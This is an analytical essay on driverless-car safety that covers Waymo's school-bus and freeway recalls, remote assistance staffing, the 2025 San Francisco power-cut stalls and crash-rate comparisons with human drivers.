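Waymo explained the cause to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars also had features meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the road.

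A person with the same two rules would see at once that the driver of a bus with its arm out is not trying to go anywhere. The example fits Dreyfus's point that rules need further rules about when to apply them. Even to describe the fault when it asked Waymo for records, NHTSA had to specify passing a bus that was about to load or unload, was doing so, was finishing, or had its arm extended at any other time.

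The illegal school bus passes caused no collisions. Waymo knew of 12 citations, while Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin school officials counted at least five more illegal passes after the update. Some of those cars may not have received it yet, but at best the fix was not immediately complete.

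Waymo also maintained that the updated cars did better than human drivers, which is a low standard. The national association of state school-transport directors estimated that Americans illegally passed school buses more than 43 million times in the 2022–23 school year. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so they illegally pass a bus about once every 70,000 miles. At that rate, 3,067 cars driving 150 miles a day would illegally pass six or seven buses every day. The known Waymo incidents are far fewer than that rate would produce over two months, although nobody has a complete count. Most people who pass buses know what the stop arm means, so understanding a situation does not guarantee that a driver will act well in it.

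School buses are also common in every American city, so this failure occurred in a familiar situation. Two parts of a program interacted badly, and more thorough testing could have caught the problem. The failure is better evidence for Cummings's argument about coding errors than for the claim that machines will always encounter unexpected situations on the road.

### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

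Waymo has had trouble with freeway roadworks for longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents of that spring, and Rivers reported on recall documents that cover the autumn.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past signs for closed ramps into roadworks |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
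| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software in all its driverless cars |
| October 1 to November 9 | Waymo's cars have 11 more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

In May, according to NHTSA's report, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes one of the passengers, Elliot Slade, who wrote that his car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, and that he had "felt utterly helpless". Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began near a point where all the lanes merged.

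Most people would understand that a row of cones means somebody has closed the lane, probably because there are workers behind it, and a driver who is unsure can follow the other cars. The layout of roadworks changes from night to night, so a program may process each layout as a slightly new arrangement of cones, signs and lorries, even though they all mean much the same thing to a person.

The clearest failure of understanding came on November 6, when a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In a traffic break, police drive slowly ahead of the traffic to hold it back, for instance while a crew clears the road. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down. A driver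 who had never heard of a traffic break would still have realised that the police wanted everyone to stay behind them.

Rivers reports that, according to the company, the autumn incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries. This is only partly reassuring, because even if each incident had a 24 percent chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 11. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering places where people were working.

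Waymo tried to fix the problem more than once. After the April incidents, it kept its cars off freeways until it had improved how they responded to closures, but a month later seven cars drove between cones. The June update made the software better at recognising roadworks and responding to emergency vehicles. It also gave roadworks more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in them, but the incidents of October and November followed. According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with that history. The department told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November events came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The rate of incidents per mile may still have fallen, but Waymo has not said how far its cars drove on freeways in each period.

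Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides nationwide, and on November 20 it issued two recalls covering its whole fleet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far has been to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, the weakness Cummings had described to the Senate ten years earlier. Rivers indicates that Waymo fixed this in software before it filed the notice.

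*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle roadworks, emergency scenes and other complex freeway conditions before California lifts the ban. Meanwhile, the company has in effect shrunk its operating domain to exclude freeways, where it is now testing with trained specialists back behind the wheel. This is a sensible response to a situation the software cannot handle, but people at the company and the regulator had to recognise the problem, and they did so only after many incidents.

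### People also fail in strange situations

Supporters reply that the objection compares a real machine with an ideal person. About 900 people a year die in American work-zone crashes, nearly all of which involve human drivers. Drivers do not always stop to check what they have hit, and more than 2,000 Americans a year die in hit-and-run crashes. Chandra and colleagues noted that airline crews, too, are often poorly prepared for emergencies they have not trained for.

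Human drivers and driverless cars both make the mistake of driving into floodwater. In April 2026 a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water carried it into a creek. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that meant the cars tended to slow but not stop on faster roads when a lane might be too deeply flooded to cross. People also misjudge floods, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reports that more than half of flood-related drownings happen when somebody drives into dangerous water. Waymo had not solved the problem by November, when heavy rain in the Bay Area left one of its cars stranded at an intersection and another stopped in the middle of a flooded road. Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, reports that the company paused its service until conditions improved.

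A driverless car could handle strange situations worse than people do and still crash less overall, as an invented example shows. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles and meet 20 very strange situations in that distance. If they crash in 1 percent of those situations, strange situations account for 0.2 of their crashes and ordinary driving for the other 3.8. Now suppose a driverless car avoids 70 percent of the ordinary crashes but crashes in 3 percent of the strange situations. Its total is 1.14 + 0.6, or 1.74 crashes per million miles, less than half the human figure. It would have to crash in about 14 percent of the strange situations to lose its advantage.

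So the removal argument can succeed even if every step of the adaptability objection is correct. Whether it does depends on the actual figures and on the severity of crashes, which the calculation ignores. A fleet that crashed less often but sometimes drove into a road crew at speed might still do more harm than human drivers.

The other common reply is that a fleet shares each lesson, just as it shares each fault. Waymo's experience suggests that this works best when engineers can say exactly what the lesson is. Its engineers found the faulty interaction behind the school-bus incidents within weeks and changed it. The lesson of the roadworks was broader and harder to pass on, as three rounds of incidents show. A person who had strayed into a closed lane by missing a sign would probably be wary of cones afterwards as well, but correcting how a program responds to closed ramps does not necessarily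 improve how it handles cones in the next lane.

### Do learned models cope better?

The most ambitious reply is that newer systems are acquiring something like the general knowledge that people rely on. Older driving software had separate parts for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning a route through them, with many rules written by hand. Developers are now training large models that combine more of these tasks. Some developers start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, hoping it will recognise a parade or a fire engine even if its driving data contain few of them.

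Waymo described such a design in December 2025. One part of its model reacts quickly to sensor data, and a slower part, trained with the help of Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. In the company's example, a car that recognises a burning vehicle can choose another way even if there is room to drive past it. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a learned simulator that generates scenes its cars have seldom or never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. The simulator extends Pomerleau's trick of shifting the camera images and has a similar limit, because engineers still need to generate the right kinds of scene.

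Researchers have begun to test whether these models do better in unfamiliar scenes. In 2025 Waymo released 4,021 clips of situations that each make up less than 0.03 percent of ordinary driving. Human raters gave scores out of 10 to several paths the car could take at a critical moment in a clip. A program scores well if the path it plans for the next five seconds is close to one the raters liked. Poutine, a model by Luke Rowe and colleagues, won that year's contest with a score of 7.99. An earlier version, tested on a different set of the clips, scored 8.12, almost the same as the path the recorded car actually took.

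That result is impressive for a fairly small model, but it does not show adaptability. Poutine had trained on 11 hours of similar clips, so the test scenes, though rare on the road, were not entirely new to it. It also planned only a few seconds at a time from recordings. In a real car, a slightly wrong path changes the situation the car must handle next, and errors can build up.

Nvidia's researchers tested more directly whether reasoning helps. Their model, Alpamayo-R1 (2025), writes a short explanation of the scene before it plans a path. On difficult cases, its plans were up to 12 percent more accurate than those of a version that only planned, and in simulation it less often came too close to other road users. This improvement is useful, but most of the error remains.

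Other results are discouraging. Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models that work with both pictures and text questions about driving scenes. When the researchers degraded or removed the pictures, the models often still gave plausible answers. The models were evidently relying on what such scenes are usually like. This knowledge helps when a scene is ordinary and the camera is dirty, but in a strange scene it could make matters worse, because the car would respond as if the road were normal. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of the pictures.

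More data and computing power should continue to help. Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that their model's predictions of how road users would move improved steadily with the computing power used in training, following a power law. This means each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the remaining error by about the same proportion, so each improvement is smaller than the last and some error always remains. The chance of something new in the Good–Turing example similarly falls steadily but never reaches zero.

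The best evidence from the road still comes from Waymo's own fleet, and it is mixed. The company uses its newer models in thousands of cars, which handle most situations in city driving, including many that Levy and Murnane would have thought impossible to program. But the school-bus fault appeared after a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and the November recalls covered both the newest generation of Waymo's system and the previous one. It is unclear which part of the software failed on the freeways, but whatever general knowledge the models had was not enough to keep the cars out of closed lanes.

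A car may not need to interpret every scene correctly if it can detect when it has failed to. It can then slow down, stop somewhere safe or request advice from a person. Waymo's June update partly took this approach by slowing the car when it might have entered roadworks. In the worst incidents, however, the cars gave no sign that they had detected a problem with their interpretation. Cruise's software misread the impact and set the car moving again, and Waymo's cars drove through the cones at speed.

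## Who still helps a driverless car?

Companies keep people on duty to answer driverless cars' requests for advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies described this work in letters to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about it in February 2026. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this driver assistance with the assistant outside the car.

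### How a request works

Waymo has given the most detailed account, in its letter to Markey and in *Fleet response* (2024). If one of its cars approaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern, for example, the software sends a remote assistance agent a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. It may do this even when it could continue without an answer. The question goes to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of request. The easiest requests are to check whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones are to find a way round an obstacle.

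The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the recording. The agent can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent guided a car into a private driveway, which the car would not normally enter, to let a truck through a narrow street.

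The software keeps driving while it waits, and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. When advice arrives, the software checks it against current sensor data and can reject it. In another example, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the agent's next request may come from a different car.

If the connection fails, the car is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, treats this as an admission that the cars depend on people. They do need people to finish some journeys, but a car that can stop safely by itself handles a lost connection much better than a remotely driven one, which is left without a driver.

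The car's ability to reject advice is a weaker safeguard than the companies suggest. They all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. Software can check a proposed path for cyclists because it can detect them, but it is much less able to check an answer about what a scene means, because it requested help when its own interpretation was uncertain. Remote assistance therefore brings back a little of the human error that, according to the removal argument, driverless cars would eliminate.

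An agent also cannot help if the software does not detect that it needs help. Philip Koopman points out in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 did not wait for remote help before it moved. Waymo told Markey that its cars will pull over after detecting a collision whether or not a person has confirmed it, but did not explain how the software makes sure that nobody is under the car.

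### Advice and remote driving

Most of the companies say their staff advise the car and never drive it. The main practical reason is delay. Waymo's signals typically take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. At 30 miles an hour, a remote driver in the Philippines would see the road as it was when the car was 11 feet further back, and the car would travel another 11 feet before a command to brake reached it, even if the driver reacted instantly. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The same delay hardly matters when an agent is telling a stationary car which lane is closed.

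Some companies allow a form of remote driving. As a last resort, Tesla's operators can take control of a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also use remote driving. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Aurora and Zoox told Markey that their staff cannot drive the vehicles remotely.

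Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person doesn't need an accelerator to count as a driver. He sees a case for saying that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests help. But Level 4 is the better description because Waymo's agents, unlike a Level 2 driver, don't watch the road before the car contacts them and are never responsible for avoiding collisions.

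Koopman is right, however, that an agent can take part in the driving. Agents don't control steering or speed, which make up the innermost control loop, but an agent who chooses a lane or proposes a path briefly joins the middle loop. In 2025 Waymo had the auditor TÜV SÜD examine its programme, and TÜV SÜD found that it met the definition of remote assistance. But an industry consortium had written that definition, with Aurora leading the work.

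### How often people help

Cruise disclosed more than its rivals have since. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that people were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, and a spokesperson added that an assistance session typically began every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* reports that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) quotes Vogt as saying that the car often resolved the problem before anyone looked. Many other sessions were requests to confirm that the car could proceed, which took seconds.

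Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, half of them in the Philippines, according to its letter. *Advice, not control* (2026), on Waymo's blog, compares this with a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The newsletter Understanding AI, quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat*, called 70 a surprisingly small number.

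The difference from Cruise is smaller than it looks, because many of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 are moving at a time, or 23 for each agent. Even if every agent were always helping one moving car, only 4.4 percent of those cars would be getting help. The true share must be lower, since agents need spare time to answer quickly and some are dealing with collisions or dirty cars. Waymo's cars therefore probably get human help for a smaller share of their driving time than the top of Cruise's range, but the staffing figure isn't enough to work out how much smaller. The fleet had also grown by about half by November.

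| Company | What remote staff can do | What it has disclosed | What it has withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise, or in rare cases move a stopped car at 2 mph | About 70 agents on duty; typical delays | How often people help; its rules on cars per agent |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Centres in Austin and Palo Alto | How often people help; number of staff; delays |
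| Zoox | Advise or suggest a path | Several centres, all in the United States; a worst-case delay of 333 milliseconds | How often people help; number of staff |

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often people help. Waymo argued that the figure would reveal too much to competitors, and that the raw number of requests means little because the software resolves most of them itself. The second objection is reasonable, but Markey also asked how often a person's input changed what the car did, and the objection would not apply to that figure. Waymo did say that its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6 percent now, which shows that the software has improved at one task but not whether the total number of sessions has fallen.

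Tesla has also kept people in its cars. When its Austin service opened in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in January 2026. A car with a monitor who is expected to step in is not driverless, even if the driver's seat is empty. Tesla (2026) told California's regulator that in the San Francisco Bay Area, a person drives each car using the company's driver assistance.

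### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But during the outage the software sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

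Waymo (2026) later gave the regulator its account of the day, and the city's transport agency gave another in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The following sequence draws on both accounts.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
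| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

A small shortage of agents can cause a long queue. As an invented example, suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 130 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 150 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a car making a new request waits more than two minutes for an agent. Staffing that copes with average demand may therefore fail in an emergency. Requests normally come from unrelated problems in different places, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

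Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them because of ordinary traffic. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Agents who deal with one car at a time may not realise which one has to move first.

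Waymo's telephone line for the emergency services was overwhelmed too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had already struggled to get through on the same line during an emergency the previous June, although Waymo described the power cut as a "novel challenge" for its fleet.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He has pointed out that the more cautious a car is about proceeding alone, the more staff a company needs to handle a surge in requests for help. Waymo had given its cars a cautious rule but did not have enough people to support it when a large part of a city lost power.

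Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo solved the problem partly by taking people out of the decision. This supports the fifth premise of the removal argument, that a human backup is not necessarily safer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at some others the human check caused them to block the road.

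Tesla drew the opposite lesson in its filing, telling the regulator that its Bay Area cars, which all had drivers, had completed every ride that day. That is a fair argument for having a person at the wheel during a blackout, although Tesla did not say how many rides it had provided.

### Mappers, roadside crews and firefighters

Other people help before a driverless car carries its first passenger. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that Waymo and Cruise spent years sending cars with human drivers around San Francisco to collect data and map the city. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo would begin the same way there, mapping streets and testing cars with specialist drivers at the wheel.

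When a car cannot continue and remote advice fails, somebody has to go to it. Waymo tells passengers that a roadside crew will arrive within a few minutes and drive them to their destination. In an emergency, police officers or firefighters may have to act first. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer at a shooting scene in Austin got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker, and take the controls themselves if neither works.

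Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars by December 2025. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives agreed with officials that driverless cars relied too much on emergency workers. A taxi driver who blocks an ambulance can move out of the way, but if a driverless car blocks one, a public employee who is needed elsewhere may have to move it. Crash statistics do not measure this burden on public employees. They would also omit the death of a patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because a driverless car had blocked it.

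### Mindell's argument that full autonomy is a myth

David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that automation changes people's place in a system but does not remove them from it. He had worked with deep-sea robots and studied airliners, military drones and spacecraft, fields in which people had used remote and automatic machines for decades. He rejected the idea that machines naturally progress from human control to remote control and then to full autonomy. Like Hollnagel and Dekker, he denied that a machine can simply replace a person.

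Mindell's argument begins with the designers, who decide in advance how a machine should behave, so their intentions and assumptions continue to shape what it does. In San Francisco, cars waited at dark traffic signals because someone at Waymo had decided that they should. Other people choose the machine's tasks, maintain it and deal with whatever it cannot handle, including the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described. Mindell concluded that no useful machine is fully autonomous, and that engineers should ask where people can contribute most instead of trying to eliminate them.

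Mindell's best evidence is historical. The Apollo lunar module could land automatically, but on all six moon landings the commander took partial control for the final descent. Military drones have no pilot on board but need large crews on the ground. Mindell expected cars to develop in a similar way and thought Google was wrong to design one without a steering wheel. Michael Nees made a related point in The Conversation the same year, noting that Google had patented a system for "stuck" cars to contact a remote assistance centre.

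Mindell was right that companies would need people behind the scenes. But his point about designers doesn't show that the car still has a driver. Automatic lifts also contain their designers' decisions, and an engineer comes when one gets stuck, but they still replaced the lift operator. Waymo's passengers already travel with nobody on board who is expected to drive, which is more automation than Mindell thought sensible.

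Supporters of driverless cars reply that a person who helps every few thousand miles, and never has to react in a split second, is not a driver in any ordinary sense. Changing Lanes compares the work to air traffic control. Brad Templeton, who once advised Google's car project, argued in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* (2023) that even Cruise's frequent requests for help were not about safety.

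The claim about split-second duties is well founded, at least for companies that do not use remote driving. Remote assistance therefore avoids two of the worst problems with a backup in the driver's seat. Agents do not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, because they only need to pay attention when a request arrives, and they can take time to understand the scene if the car has stopped.

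"Every few thousand miles" is harder to believe. With one request every 3,000 miles, Waymo's four million miles a week would produce about 1,300 requests, and each of the 70 agents on duty would receive one roughly every nine hours. Waymo is unlikely to keep that many people working around the clock for so few requests, so requests must be much more common, though those in which a person prevents a crash could easily be that rare.

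Mindell holds that the real choice is between different ways of combining people and machines, so the removal argument is wrong to present it as a choice between a person and no person. His view also casts doubt on the fourth premise, that little of value is lost by taking the person away, because companies found human judgement valuable enough to pay remote staff for it. On the supporters' view, the argument still holds in a narrower form, in which the companies remove the person from the driving itself and keep a few people on call. Little may then be lost by removing the driver, because one agent can make up for the absence of dozens of drivers.

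On either view, *D*, the driverless crash total, already includes whatever the remote staff contribute. A good safety record is therefore evidence about the cars and their helpers together, and it would become less reliable if a company cut its staff or let its fleet outgrow them. The power cut tested how much the cars depend on that help. For about an hour before Waymo suspended its service, agents could not keep up with requests, and the harm the city described came from cars blocking the way. That suggests the cars need people mainly to keep moving, and much less to avoid hitting things.

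## Do driverless cars crash less often than people?

Waymo's driverless cars have now driven enough miles to test the removal argument's conclusion directly, by comparing their crashes with those people would have had over the same distance.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for these cars, or 182 in all. At Waymo's human benchmark rate of 3.77 per million, people would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. The company's count includes every injury crash in which another vehicle or road user touched its car, regardless of who was at fault or hurt.

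| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance affects these counts, but too little to explain the differences. If the cars drove the same distance again, they could easily have 157 or 210 injury crashes instead of 182, which puts the reduction between 79 and 85 percent. With only three serious crashes, the range is wider, from about 85 to 99 percent. The results have been steady as the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) reported in March, after 170 million miles, that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 92 percent fewer serious ones.

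### Crashes at intersections and from behind

The gains vary a great deal with the type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
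| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Following from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Without them, the overall reduction would be 89 percent. A car can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the vehicle in front. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than people did, a much larger difference than for being hit from behind.

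Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all the companies that report driverless crashes in the United States. In any two-car rear-end crash, one car strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group do each equally often. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes under most definitions.

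Many of the remaining crashes seem to begin with other drivers. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, covers 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag. The journalist who read the crash reports was struck by how many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo wrote those reports, so they should be read with some caution. When Jang had a language model sort such reports, it tended to follow the company's account. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

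The pattern also helps explain why the record is much better than the Insurance Institute's forecast that driverless cars would prevent about a third of crashes. The forecast did not count crashes that a machine would prevent by obeying the law, and people often crash at intersections because someone runs a light or misjudges a gap. The comparison is loose, because the forecast included freeways and assumed that every vehicle was driverless. But the second difference should have made a large reduction harder for Waymo, whose cars still share the road with people who run into them.

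### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Total crash counts are a poor guide to safety. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's review of federal data, counted 1,200 crashes involving Waymo cars between June 2025 and July 2026. But the company must report very minor contacts, including bumps that most people would not call the police about. In 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour.

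The benchmark therefore starts from police records of crashes involving cars and other passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles people drove. Counting vehicles matters because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two cars. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's figures count each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing them with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 would make its crash rate look about 1.7 times as high, relative to human drivers, as it is.

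Next, the researchers correct for injury crashes that nobody reports. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so every 68 recorded crashes represent about 100 actual ones. The correction raises the human benchmark by almost half, from about 2.56 to 3.77, and Waymo's reduction from 74 to 82 percent. Omitting it would understate Waymo's reduction, because Waymo has to report every injury that anybody alleges. However, the 32 percent is a national estimate, and the true share may differ from city to city.

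Finally, researchers match the human benchmark to the streets where Waymo's cars drive. Suppose that people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their overall rate is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 80 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5.2, the rate people would have if they drove where the taxis do.

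The matching is reasonable, but it has a large effect, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The rates for its own cars vary much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The reduction is therefore larger in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Los Angeles (65 percent) mainly because the human benchmark is higher. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area around San Francisco and did not match streets, found a human rate of 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Correcting for unreported crashes raises that to about 1.9, and against that benchmark Waymo's reduction in the city would be about 64 percent.

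Waymo cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day because human mileage figures are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so better matching could help the company if its taxis do more of their driving at night than most people do. The cities in the comparison have little snow. The record also leaves out freeways, so it does not cover the driving that California stopped in November.

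### Other ways of counting

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, where reviewers can check it, but the studies are still not independent of the company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that their comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction at intersections.

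The study by Teoh and colleagues is the best independent check, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has no stake in Waymo and used a different method. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count, whereas the institute's researchers removed minor crashes from the driverless count. This avoided the need to estimate unreported human crashes, but the researchers had to judge each driverless crash from a short, often vague description. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on every case.

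Their overall figure of 68 percent fewer crashes covers crashes with and without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". He also warned that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

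Insurance claims are another measure that does not depend on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of claims by other people for damage or injury. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Claims depend partly on who was liable, so they come closer to measuring crashes the car helped to cause. One weakness is that a company with recordings of every crash may be better able to defeat a claim than an ordinary driver.

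### What the objections would change

Waymo's cars drive empty to their next passenger, so many have nobody inside when they crash. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury count without making the driving safer. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 crashes may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 with an occupied car. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, there would have been about 29 possible injury crashes instead of 21. Applying the same increase to Waymo's 182 injury crashes would bring them to about 252, and the reduction would fall from 82 to 75 percent.

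Jang used a different measure, the share of fairly serious crashes in which somebody was hurt. This was 28 percent for driverless cars and 66 percent for human drivers, and empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. The airbag figures are the clearest evidence that empty cars cannot explain Waymo's whole advantage. Airbags in a Waymo car inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo does not correct for unreported crashes in this comparison, yet the reduction is still 82 percent.

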